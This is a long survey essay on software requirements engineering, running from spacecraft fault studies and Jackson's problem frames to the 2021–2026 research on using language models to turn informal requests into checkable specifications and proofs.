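### Errors in Voyager and Galileo

To learn how often software fails in this way, researchers have to go through fault records, because three accidents are too few to show it. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied software errors found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. She classed an error as safety-related if its effects could have been significant or catastrophic, and found 87 such errors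 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo.

She traced each error back in three steps, from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and from there to the weakness in the project that had made the mistake likely. The program faults fell into four classes:

- In a behavioural fault, the software has the required function but performs it incorrectly. This was the largest class, with 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo.
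- In an operating fault, the software omits a required operation, often a check that incoming data are reasonable.
- In a conditional fault, a condition or limit has the wrong value. Almost three-quarters of these faults were safety-related.
- In an interface fault, the software interacts incorrectly with another part of the system.

Misunderstood requirements were the main human mistake behind the first three classes. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind, a requirement was missing. The interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between the developers and other teams, such as the systems engineers, and much of the information the developers had not been given was about how the hardware behaved. Errors that did not affect safety more often originated in the design phase.

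Lutz's study is often good evidence that dangerous software errors are not mostly slips in the code, but her classes do not match the division into R, S and W. A program with a behavioural fault has departed from its functional requirements, so a tester who understands those requirements can find the fault by running the program. Only the missing requirements and the undocumented hardware resemble the Warsaw case, in which the computers did as specified. The projects found all of these errors before deployment, so the records show late repairs rather than lost spacecraft.

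### Later counts

Spacecraft engineers have continued to report similar results. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, observe that people continue to discover requirements for complicated systems after deployment. A NASA article (2013) describes a review of 130 root causes, most of which came from a poor understanding of what a function or interface had to do, not from coding errors. The article also gives a reason for caution about such records. Late in a project, engineers can usually change only the software, so they change it to make up for hardware faults too.

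*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* is the widest collection, covering 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace. Prokop concluded that additional code could have prevented 40% of the incidents. Fewer than a fifth were programming errors in the traditional sense, and none came from a compiler or an operating system. In 85% of the incidents, the software produced a wrong output instead of stopping. A monitoring program can easily detect a crash, but a wrong output may look exactly like a right one to anyone who has only the information the software had.

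The 40% includes poor models of physics and unexpected inputs as well as missing requirements, so it is not a count of false domain assumptions. Prokop doubts that better requirements documents would have caught all of these cases. In 2007, a group of F-22 fighters lost their navigation and communication systems when they crossed the International Date Line. A requirement could have covered the date line, but Prokop suggests that a realistic test flight might have been a better way to find the problem.

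Outside aerospace, Berry and four colleagues studied 134 defect reports from 16 commercial projects at one company, as described in Berry's *Software Requirements* (2025). They distinguish requirements that add something new to a product from requirements that follow from what the product already does. For a calculator, providing a division key is the first kind and detecting a zero denominator is the second. Of the 134 defects, 96.3% came from missing requirements of the second kind, which the developers could in principle have worked out before coding. The share was almost the same in the eight projects that wrote all their requirements first and the eight that wrote them in stages.

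That percentage leaves out the few defects that were coding errors, which an earlier study had removed, so every remaining report concerned a missing requirement of one group or the other. One co-author, who had worked at the company, classified all the reports about ten years after last seeing them. When three of her colleagues who did not know the business tried the same task, they agreed poorly with one another, and two of them disagreed with their own earlier answers. The team could not obtain repair costs, and their figure of up to ten times the cost for a late repair comes from other research.

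The study found that people need knowledge of the business to *classify* a missing requirement. It did not test whether the developers missed these requirements because they knew too little about the business. Research on domain knowledge mostly offers remedies and seldom measures the harm of lacking it. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (Araújo, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 75 papers, of which 71 contribute methods, techniques or tools. Berry has also argued since 1995 that a team needs some people who are ignorant of the subject, because they ask the apparently stupid questions that expose what the experts take for granted. At Boeing, such a person might have asked what else happens in the cockpit when the sensor fails.

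### Selection, hindsight and careful testing

These records all come from failures. Assumptions that held don't appear in accident reports, so nobody can use the reports to calculate what proportion of assumptions turn out to be false. Prokop's collection is even more selective, because it includes an incident only if the software could, in hindsight, have been written differently.

Hindsight also makes the false assumption look more obvious than it was. Before the Warsaw accident, "both shock absorbers carry 6,300 kg" was one of a great many assumptions about tyres, pilots, sensors and weather, nearly all of which were true whenever it mattered. Obstacle analysis can draw engineers' attention to such assumptions, but someone still has to decide which ones to spend money on. Prokop's team tried to allow for hindsight by asking whether each project could reasonably have known about the problem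 in advance. They judged that 16% could not, including the 737 MAX but not Mars Polar Lander, and described this judgement as highly subjective.

The high share of requirements errors is partly a result of careful testing. Suppose that two projects each begin with 100 coding errors and 20 requirements errors, and that both test only against the specification, so they find none of the requirements errors. The first project finds 50 of its coding errors, so requirements account for 20 of the remaining 70 errors, or 29%. The second is building flight software and finds 98, so requirements account for 20 of the remaining 22, or 91%. Aerospace figures are therefore a poor guide to the share in an ordinary office program, which probably still has many coding errors. They do suggest that as programmers get better at meeting specifications, a larger share of the remaining failures will come from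 the requirements and assumptions.

Nancy Leveson studied a series of spacecraft accidents and found that, in several of the official reports, investigators implicated the software without examining how it was developed. Those reports therefore do not show whether the developers had overlooked the assumption that failed or had written it down and trusted it.

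## 2001 to 2015: problem frames and objections to the account

In 2005, Jackson offered an explanation of why developers overlook assumptions that later cause accidents, using a distinction from Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who studied how engineers acquire knowledge. In normal design, engineers build another version of a familiar device and know in advance which concerns need most attention. Car designers, for example, usually assume four wheels without thinking about it. In radical design, nobody has built such a device before, so engineers can't predict from experience where problems will arise. Jackson thought developers were often doing radical design when they overlooked the assumptions behind well-known software failures.

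Problem frames were Jackson's attempt to make more of software development normal. A problem frame is a pattern for a class of simple software problems. It defines the kinds of things the machine deals with, how they are connected, and the form the satisfaction argument must take. Jackson introduced frames in his 1995 book and devoted another book to them in 2001.

### Diagrams and domains

A developer begins by drawing the machine, the requirement, and the relevant parts of the world, which Jackson calls domains. Here is a simplified diagram for stopping a rising lift car level with a floor, which is one small part of controlling a lift.

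```
LIFT CONTROLLER ----- a ----- LIFT EQUIPMENT <- - - b - - - CAR STOPS LEVEL
   (machine)                     (domain)                    (requirement)
```

The solid line, *a*, stands for the shared phenomena: the motor's switch and polarity, which the controller sets, and the floor sensors, which the equipment sets. The dashed line, *b*, connects the requirement to its subject, the car's position. The arrowhead means that the requirement constrains the equipment and doesn't merely refer to it. Since the car's position is not among the phenomena at *a*, the developer has to explain how the controller can influence it.

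In *Problem Analysis and Structure*, written for a summer school in 2000, Jackson sorts domains into three main types, according to what a developer can rely on. The lift equipment is a causal domain, in which one event predictably leads to another. The motor turns a drum, the drum winds a cable, and the cable raises the car, so the controller can move the car without being directly connected to it. But motors burn out and brakes fail, and causal domains are generally much less reliable than computers.

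People are a biddable domain, which means a developer can ask them to do something but can't make them do it. A developer can still rely on physical limits. The operator of a steel press can't have a hand under the hammer while holding down a button six feet away, and a safe controller can depend on that. Some people can be relied on to follow instructions more than others. Jackson would assume that pilots and train drivers follow them, and would deal with their mistakes as a separate problem. The software in a cash machine, however, has to allow for everything a customer could physically do. The Boeing 737 MAX shows a limit to the assumption about pilots, because even a trained crew can't follow instructions that the manufacturer left out of the manual.

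A lexical domain consists of data, such as a file or a database. A pair of integers is no longer a pair if one integer is missing, whereas a bicycle missing a wheel is still a bicycle, though a broken one. Developers therefore describe a lexical domain by definitions and grammars instead of causes and effects.

### The basic frames

Cox, Hall and Rapanotti (2005), in *A roadmap of problem frames research*, list five basic frames from Jackson's 2001 book.

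| Frame | What the machine has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required Behaviour | Make part of the world behave in a certain way | Brake a car automatically |
| Commanded Behaviour | Make part of the world behave as an operator commands | Raise a crane's hook when the driver moves a lever |
| Information Display | Keep a display in step with part of the world | Show guests in a hotel lobby where the lifts are |
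| Workpieces | Let a user create and edit texts, pictures or other data | Edit a video recorder's list of programmes to record |
| Transformation | Turn input data into output data according to rules | Turn a month's time sheets into payslips |

Stopping the lift fits the Required Behaviour frame. For this frame, the developer must complete an argument of a fixed form, showing that the required behaviour follows from how the machine and the domain behave.

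In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson considers a lift whose car is required to stop within a quarter of an inch of the floor.

1. Specification: when the sensor for the chosen floor comes on, the controller immediately switches the motor off.
2. Domain properties: the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. Once the motor is off, the car rises another 8 inches and halts.
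3. Requirement: the car halts at −8.25 + 8 = −0.25 inches, which is just close enough.

"Immediately" is too vague for a programmer, but developers can derive a time limit from the same argument. The car can overshoot this position by half an inch before it is too high. At 40 inches a second, it covers that distance in 12.5 milliseconds, so the controller must switch the motor off within that time. Developers can also use the argument to decide what to measure in the building. If worn brakes let the car rise 10 inches instead of 8, it stops 1.75 inches above the floor and passengers may trip, even though the controller has met its specification.

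Besides this argument, each frame comes with a list of concerns. For the lift they include:

- Initialisation. When the power returns after a cut, the car may be between floors. A programmer can set a variable to "ground floor", but that doesn't move the car.
- Breakage. Reversing the motor while it is running may damage it, so the controller must never do so.
- Reliability. Sensors and motors fail. Jackson would have a separate part of the software look for failures, so that the main argument can assume working equipment.
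- Identities. The controller receives a signal at a numbered port. If an electrician has swapped the wires from two floors, the car stops at the wrong one.

Frames are attractive because none of this requires unusual insight. A developer who has never worked on lifts would still know to ask what happens after a power cut.

### Sorting packages

Realistic systems nearly always combine several frames. Jackson illustrates this with a machine that sorts packages. A reader scans the label on each package, and the package slides down branching pipes to one of many bins. A computer sets the switches at the branches. Sensors in the pipes detect that a package has passed, but not which one.

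The computer can work this out because packages can't overtake one another. It keeps a queue for each pipe. A package joins the first queue when the reader scans its label, and each later signal from a sensor moves the package at the head of one queue to the tail of the next. Jackson calls these queues a model of the packages. He treats building the model and using it to set the switches as separate subproblems, and warns developers never to forget that the model is distinct from the real packages.

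Suppose a small package for York does overtake a large one for Leeds. The computer confuses the two, sending the small package to Leeds and the large one to York. The system is supposed to display a message whenever a package arrives in the wrong bin. But it identifies arriving packages from the same queues, which show both in the correct bins, so no message appears. The check fails together with the routing, much as the mine's flood alarm failed together with the pump that shared its sensor.

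Combining subproblems can also reveal missing requirements. In a library, one subproblem may cover membership and another loans. Each can look complete until developers combine them and have to ask whether somebody with one week of membership left may borrow a book for two weeks.

### Choosing a frame

A list of concerns is useful only if developers recognise which list applies. Phalp and Cox (2000), in *Picking the Right Problem Frame*, tested whether students and practitioners could match frames to a variety of realistic problems. According to a summary by Cox and colleagues, people readily identified the frame when a problem fitted a single one, but not when it needed a combination. That is discouraging, since most real projects need combinations. The experiment did not test whether people who choose the right frame go on to find more false assumptions.

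In *Deriving requirements from process models via the problem frames approach* (2004), Cox, Phalp and colleagues tried problem frames on a live e-business project. The problem did not always match one of the five frames, but they found that drawing problem diagrams still helped them put the requirements in context. They were assessing their own approach. The diagrams seem to be the more robust part of Jackson's method, because they don't depend on a complete catalogue of frames.

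### Intertwined work

Problem frames depend on developers being able to state the requirement separately from the machine, which seems to conflict with Swartout and Balzer's view that people work out the two together. One of Jackson's examples supports their view. A customer wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This requirement is easy to write formally, but ordinary lift equipment can't tell one passenger from another, so no program running on it can meet the requirement. The customer learns this only when somebody considers the equipment, and then has to buy different equipment or drop the requirement.

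Jackson answers that his approach does not prescribe an order of work. A team can write a requirement, discover that no machine could meet it, and change it, as long as the requirement, the specification and the domain assumptions fit together in the end. This concedes most of what Swartout and Balzer claimed about practice, but a sentence about passengers is still a different kind of statement from a sentence about motor switches, whichever the team writes first. In practice, the team has to check the argument again after each change, and a team that changes its mind every week will be tempted to stop checking.

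### Preferences and degrees

Jureta, Mylopoulos and Faulkner object in *Revisiting the Core Ontology and Problem in Requirements Engineering* (2008) that Zave and Jackson's three kinds of statement don't cover everything customers tell developers. The journal version, *A core ontology for requirements*, lists beliefs, desires, intentions and evaluations.

Suppose the owner of an office block says that the lift must come when somebody calls it. The owner would also like short waits and low electricity bills, and cares more about the waits. One design sends empty cars to the ground floor every morning, and another leaves them where they are. Both bring the lift when called, so W and S imply R for both. Zave and Jackson's criterion therefore gives no reason to choose between them, though the owner would prefer the first.

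Borgida, Ernst and colleagues designed a modelling language, Techne, around the revised account. Analysts can mark a goal as mandatory or optional and record that the customer prefers one goal to another. They can also add quality constraints, which could turn "short waits" into "nine passengers in ten wait less than 30 seconds". Developers then look for the best acceptable design instead of any acceptable one.

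Jackson had limited his 1997 paper to functional requirements, which describe what the system should do. He gave seven examples of things people call requirements and thought he would probably include only two. "The operator interface must be easy to learn" was a doubtful case. He therefore left out other kinds of requirements deliberately, but the omission matters because Zave and Jackson had offered a criterion for when requirements work is finished. The owner of the office block would not consider the work finished if nobody had asked about waiting times.

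Jureta and colleagues widened what a customer can ask for and gave developers a way to compare designs, but developers still need a satisfaction argument to show how each design would produce the result. For example, the claim that sending lift cars to the ground floor shortens waits assumes that most people enter the building there in the morning, which may be false in a block with an underground car park.

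### Requirements as guesses about a design

A more radical criticism is that many projects have few or no requirements. In *The Illusion of Requirements in Software Development*, Ralph (2013) reports at least three projects that did not produce a single meaningful requirement. The statements the teams called requirements were goals, design decisions, or items on a wish list or to-do list.

Ralph defines a goal as a change that people want in the environment, and a requirement as a feature that a design must have to achieve the goal. If *n* possible designs would achieve a goal *g*, and their sets of features are *F*₁ to *F*ₙ, the requirements are the features that all the designs share:

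*R*(*g*) = *F*₁ ∩ *F*₂ ∩ … ∩ *F*ₙ.

There may be no features that all the possible solutions share. A company that wants to shorten its employees' working hours could buy better tools or hire more people, and these solutions have almost nothing in common. Even if the known designs share features, somebody may think of another design that lacks them. In Ralph's example, a company writes a specification for a sophisticated antivirus system. At the review, someone asks why the company doesn't switch to an operating system that has fewer problems with viruses. The supposed requirements turn out to be features of one solution. Ralph suggests that a website for selling cameras may really require a shopping cart, but even this is doubtful, since the site could put a "buy now" button next to each camera.

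Ralph admits that his definition is strict. A feature might only make success more likely. If a well-informed person says the board will reject anything that doesn't work on an iPhone, that may be enough to justify a requirement. He rejects letting analysts call some requirements optional, which he thinks would add to the confusion. He also rejects conditional requirements, such as "if it is a website, it must comply with HTML5", because they could turn almost any design decision into a requirement.

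Much of the disagreement is about terminology. Ralph uses "goal" for roughly what Jackson calls a requirement, and "requirement" for a feature of the thing developers build, which is closer to a specification. In the antivirus example, the requirement in Jackson's sense is that malware doesn't harm the network. The company could meet it by installing an antivirus system or by switching operating systems, though switching relies on a different assumption, that attackers won't target the new system. Read this way, the example is a good argument for keeping R and S apart, because the requirement stays the same whichever solution the company chooses.

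Part of the criticism remains, because a requirement in Jackson's sense can also be a guess. The company presumably wants to protect its network to stay in business, and good backups might also serve that purpose. Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019), in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, add that people don't usually have settled preferences for an analyst to collect. The analyst and the user form preferences together during the interview, and these may not last. A customer can therefore sincerely accept a requirement and want something else a month later. *The Dangerous Dogmas of Software Engineering* (2018) suggests that organisations still fix requirements early because managers want to outsource the work and sign enforceable contracts.

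### "Might" and "shall"

Ralph also predicted that designers would explore fewer alternatives if analysts presented incidental features as requirements. Mohanani, Ralph and Shreeve tested this in a 2014 experiment called "Requirements Fixation". Mohanani and colleagues later reanalysed its data and ran a second experiment.

The participants in the original experiment were 42 postgraduate students of management and engineering at Lancaster University, all with at least a year's experience in software development. They had an hour to design a health and fitness app on paper from a list of 25 features. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, whose lists were the same except that one presented the features as "ideas" ("The system might measure calorie intake") and the other as "requirements" ("The system shall measure calorie intake"). Two judges graded the anonymised designs for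 originality and practicality on a scale from 1 to 5, and a third judge settled disagreements.

The second experiment, with 34 students in Finland, compared ideas with requirements sorted into five levels of priority.

| | Ideas: mean originality | Requirements: mean originality | Ideas: mean practicality | Requirements: mean practicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 3.43 | 2.67 | 2.52 | 3.48 |
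| Second experiment (prioritised requirements) | 3.06 | 2.06 | 1.94 | 3.12 |

In the first experiment, 12 of the 21 designs based on ideas scored 4 or 5 for originality, compared with one of the 21 based on requirements. Across all possible pairs of one design from each group, the design based on ideas was more original in 66% and less original in 16%. The difference in originality is statistically significant (*p* = 0.004). The designs based on requirements scored higher for practicality, and that difference is also significant (*p* = 0.018).

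The effect is large for such a small change in wording, and it appeared again in another country with different judges. But the samples were small, the participants were not expert designers, and Mohanani was one of the two judges in the first experiment. Mohanani, Ralph and colleagues (2021) also acknowledge in *How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering* that the experiments do not establish how the wording affects creativity. People who received requirements rated the list as more important, as expected if they fixated on it, but the researchers could not show that this rating accounted for the loss of originality.

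The result is only partly unfavourable to requirements, because a hospital buying a patient monitor would probably choose the practical design over the original one. Measuring calorie intake is also something the app does, so the experiment tested what happens when analysts make features mandatory rather than testing requirements in Jackson's sense. A requirement of that kind, such as "users keep to a healthy weight", would leave designers free to drop the calorie counter.

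### An informal world

The most fundamental objection, which applies even when customers know exactly what they want, is that formal logic needs terms with sharp boundaries, and few terms that describe the world have them. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson contrasts two senses of "hit". Engineers have built keyboards so that nobody can doubt whether a user hit a key, but people can argue about whether one car hit another. He also accepts that any general statement about the world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. A formal W is therefore an approximation, and a proof that relies on it is only as accurate as W is.

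His remedy begins with choosing very few basic terms. Each needs a designation and should refer to something people can recognise reliably. "Flight" is a poor choice for an airline's system because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly the same one. Planes, take-offs and landings are much easier to recognise. The analyst can then define a "trip" as a take-off together with the same plane's next landing. The definition adds no claim about the world, so it can't be false.

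Analysts should not confuse definitions with claims. Suppose a warehouse has received 100 widgets and issued 30. An analyst can define the expected stock as receipts minus issues, which gives 70. The actual stock is the number of widgets on the shelves, and it needs its own designation because somebody has to count them. "The actual stock equals the expected stock" is a claim about the world, and a theft can make it false. If the system calls both numbers "stock" and a clerk counts 68, its vocabulary provides no way to state that two widgets are missing.

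Jackson gives a more serious example from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed only whether there was current in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson thinks the lack of an explicit designation for "the valve is shut" made this mistake easy. With a designation, a reviewer could have asked how anybody knew that the valve always followed the current.

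No designation is perfect, so Jackson asks only that each be good enough for the system's purpose and for as long as the system is in use. "*b* is a bird" is good enough for a children's zoo but not for a study of evolution. Careful designations keep the remaining "error factor" small.

This answers the problem of ambiguity well. If the terms are clear, people can test a statement and find it false, and its author can't reply that it depends on what one means. It answers the problem of exceptions less well. "The car rises another 8 inches" uses clear terms, but it is still false if the brakes are worn. Jackson also doesn't explain how to measure the error factor. Engineers can state a tolerance for the 8 inches and count how often a coin slot wrongly accepts or rejects a coin, but nobody has a similar measure of whether a whole description of an airline is close enough.

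Restricting the vocabulary can also leave out facts the system needs. A cancelled flight has no take-off, so by Jackson's definition there was no trip, and a system that recorded only trips couldn't notify passengers of the cancellation. An analyst who noticed this could designate something else, such as the sale of a seat on a numbered service, but the method can't guarantee that anyone will notice. In the turnstile example, the analysts lost "anyone who has paid" in the same way when they replaced people with counts of coins.

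The remedy is least effective when there is no reliable rule for recognising whether the customer's wish has been met. An analyst could replace "the interface is easy to learn" with "nine new operators in ten complete the training exercise within an hour". Two observers with a stopwatch would agree on whether the operators had met that target, but they might still disagree about whether the interface was easy to learn, and no further definition would settle the disagreement.

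## 2021 to 2026: language models turn informal requests into checkable specifications

An analyst who replaces "easy to learn" with a timed training exercise knows that this is a choice and can ask the customer about it. People who ask a language model for a program often don't find out that there was a choice to make. In 2021, OpenAI's Codex showed that a model could write code from a sentence of English and, as Lahiri recalls, how easily plausible code could depart from what the user meant. At the time, programmers used such models mainly to complete a line or a short block, and could read each suggestion before accepting it. By 2026, coding agents were writing whole features, and some users never looked at the code.

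Lahiri's main example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user expects [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another expects [1, 3, 4], because 2 appears more than once and every copy should be removed. A typical model writes a one-line program for the first reading. Both readings fit the request, so nobody can tell from the request alone whether the program is right.

As a remedy, Lahiri proposes intent formalization, the automatic translation of informal user intent into formal specifications that a computer can check. These specifications range from single examples to complete descriptions.

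| Form | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4] | Run the program on this input |
| Code contract | An assertion in the program that every number returned occurs exactly once in the input | Evaluate the assertion each time the program runs |
| Logical contract | For every input, the program returns a number if and only if it occurs exactly once | Prove it for all inputs with a program verifier |
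| Domain-specific language | A full description of a network message format | Generate the code from the description with a verified tool |

A more formal specification takes more work, and users often don't need much formality. The test in the first row is enough to distinguish the two readings of "remove duplicates", although a program could pass it and still fail on other lists.

Even a formal version of such a small request is hard to get right. The example comes from *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023), which gives the assertion in the second row as the correct formalization of the second reading. But a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Lahiri's 2026 version adds a second assertion, that every number occurring exactly once in the input is in the result. Together,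 the two assertions still accept the result [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate, and [4, 3, 1], which may or may not be acceptable, since the user said nothing about order.

### Measuring a specification against tests

*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) defines two measures for finding such gaps automatically. Both require only a set of tests, each with an input *i* and a correct output *o*.

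- A specification is sound if it accepts every pair (*i*, *o*) in the tests.
- To measure its completeness, one alters the correct outputs to get wrong ones, *o*′, and calculates the share of the pairs (*i*, *o*′) that the specification rejects.

Neither measure requires a program, so a developer can test a specification before anyone has written the code.

One of the specifications Lahiri tested was for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. GPT-4 had written it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, and the result to contain no repeats. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, had reviewed it by hand and labelled it "strong". For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], it gives these verdicts:

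| Output | Correct? | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| [5, 4] | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| [4] | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| [ ] | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| [6] | No | Rejects | Rejects |

The specification is sound, but it scored only 0.6 for completeness. Its condition is that a number is in the result *only if* it is in both lists, which should be "if and only if". Lahiri found two more specifications with the same label and a similar fault. One, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that no difference be larger than the answer, so an answer of a million would usually pass.

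The measures depend on good tests and realistic wrong outputs. In a few cases, a correct specification appeared unsound because somebody had copied a test wrongly, for example giving the cube of 5 as 25. Lahiri's tool generated wrong outputs through small random changes, such as dropping an element, which may not resemble the mistakes that people or models make.

Neither measure is useful alone, because a specification that accepts everything is perfectly sound and one that rejects everything is perfectly complete. The second case resembles the polar heating system, where a contradiction made the proof succeed. Soundness also requires a specification to accept all correct behavior, which the satisfaction argument does not. The turnstile specification has to forbid a push just before a friend's coin, even though that push is harmless, so a test with that sequence would make the specification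 unsound by Lahiri's measure. A program that processes lists has its whole input before it answers, so its specification never has to reject a correct output because of what might come next.

### Assertions that catch real bugs

Endres and colleagues tested whether formalized intent could find bugs in existing software. They gave models the comments programmers had written above their code and asked for postconditions, which are assertions about a function's result. The bugs came from Defects4J, a collection of past bugs in Java projects with the faulty and repaired versions of each program. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it held in every test on the repaired version and failed in at least one on the faulty version.

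In one project, a comment stated how many characters a function should display per line, but the function sometimes produced longer lines. Given the comment but not the code, GPT-4 wrote an assertion that no line exceeds that width, and the assertion caught the bug.

The postconditions caught 64 of 525 bugs across two models, GPT-4 and the open model StarChat, each tested with and without access to the faulty code. The best single combination caught 47, or 9%. Even there, a single postcondition from GPT-4 held on the repaired program only 39% of the time. The researchers could discard the rest because they had the repaired program. Later models would presumably do much better than these 2023 ones, but a developer hunting an unknown bug has no repaired program and would still have to work out whether each failed assertion pointed to a faulty program or a faulty assertion.

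### Asking the user

Since only the user can settle what the user meant, another approach is to ask, using as few questions as possible. A tool called TiCoder, which *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced, has a model write several candidate programs and several tests. It runs every test on every program and shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. If *p* programs pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is

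min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*).

With six programs, a test that three pass and three fail scores 1, and a test that five pass and one fails scores 0.2. The user says whether the test is right, and the tool discards the programs whose results conflict with that answer. A test that scores 1 eliminates half the programs whichever answer the user gives.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this with 15 people, six from industry and nine from academia. Each person did three tasks, each time looking for the one correct program among five that GPT-3.5 might have suggested. In one task they saw all five programs at once. In another they first judged two tests as right or wrong, and in the third they first supplied the expected outputs themselves.

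Participants were correct 40% of the time without tests and 84% of the time when they judged tests (*p* = 0.001). They also reported much less mental effort when judging tests. When they had to supply the outputs, they were correct 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without tests.

The improvement is large, but the conditions favoured it. The researchers had picked tests that each eliminated one or two of the faulty programs, and they gave participants a description of what the program should do and encouraged questions about it. The study therefore shows that tests help people recognise code that fits an intention they have been given, but not how well people can answer when the intention is their own and they have not thought it through.

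People can give the tool wrong answers. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so for [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. After a wrong answer, the tool discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have noticed the error if the tool had suggested 3.

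### Specifications and proofs in 2026

Two studies seem to reach different conclusions about how well models write full logical specifications. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed the study's checks for 28% of the problems. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of 161 problems adapted from HumanEval.

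Most of the difference probably comes from the measurement. Yang and colleagues counted a specification as accepting a correct output only if a model could prove this in the proof assistant Rocq. The best model completed these proofs for only 30% of the specifications that experts had written by hand, so 28% is close to the most that any specifications could have scored with that prover.

Sosso and colleagues audited CLEVER, a benchmark that accepts a specification only if the agent proves it equivalent to a reference written by a person. By that standard, the agent with the 98.8% result succeeded on 42% of the problems, mainly because 80 of the 161 references were faulty. The CLEVER team reviewed these findings and accepted all of them. For 13 further problems, the description allowed a defensible reading that differed from the reference.

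The researchers then asked the agent to list all the admissible readings of each problem it had not yet solved. It wrote 290 specifications for 105 problems, but these matched the reference for only 11 of the problems. So on small problems, agents now make fewer mistakes than the people who wrote the reference specifications. Better logic doesn't help with the remaining ambiguity, because resolving it requires knowing which reading was intended.

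Proofs about real programs have advanced even faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to check for crashes. Claude proved that the program survives every input up to 64 megabytes, not just those tried in testing. It also found hundreds of bugs in the process, and the proofs fill about 180 million lines.

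*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports proofs of key security properties of the software behind the messaging service Signal. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then found the proofs without help. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long, but no one needs to read them because a small program checks them. They rest on specifications and descriptions of the processor that people have to trust, which total about 26,000 lines, or one for every 250 lines of proof.

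Other projects automate the writing of specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study a program, decide what to specify, and prove it with almost no human labour. The agents produced over 1,200 theorems about three programs and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

Even after a proof has been checked, someone still needs to read what it proves. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof assistant, describes an AI that converted a compression library and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. This is the property that matters most to users. But a "compressor" that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, because the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller. The library also had to pass ordinary tests, which would presumably expose such a program.

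Mathematicians face the same problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released, many with Lean code attached. According to a passage from it quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code does not state the paper's main theorem in about 38 of 290 cases. OpenAI had not said that the code did, but a reader who saw only that it had passed the checker could easily assume so.

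Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications, models and assumptions become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but the evidence supports their conclusion. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) likewise reports defects that a program verifier could not detect. Tests with known answers, trials with other software, or people reading the specifications revealed them.

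### Written specifications for coding agents

Most developers who give specifications to agents write them in ordinary prose. In spec-driven development, a team keeps a document that describes what the software should do, and agents write and update the code from it. Lahiri points out that this makes code easier to trace to a purpose, but a computer can't check it against informal prose.

In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), Gabriella Gonzalez doubts that writing a specification instead of code saves any work. Her example is Symphony, a program for coordinating coding agents that OpenAI published with a specification from which others could supposedly rebuild it. The specification lists the fields of the program's data records, includes whole algorithms, and gives a formula for how long to wait before each retry. Gonzalez argues that any document precise enough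 to produce a working program reliably will end up very like code.

Gonzalez also asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell from the specification, and the result had several bugs. After she had them fixed, the program still made no progress on a request to create an empty repository. The specification was already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own program.

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who has written for the blog of its spec-driven tool Kiro, defended the practice the following month. In *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall*, he argues that critics wrongly assume the team must finish the specification first. He says teams discover requirements as they go, mostly from users, and should revise the specification each time and let agents update the code. The specification can be exact where details matter and loose elsewhere. He reports that teams that let agents work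 alone for long periods speed up the most, but he gives no figures.

Gonzalez's title is too strong if "spec" has Jackson and Zave's meaning. The turnstile specification is exact to the millisecond, yet it leaves the program's internals open. Much of the Symphony document has what Zave and Jackson called implementation bias, because it describes record fields that nobody outside the program can see. The retry formula is different because an outsider with a clock could observe the waits, and in that case the specification and the code nearly coincide.

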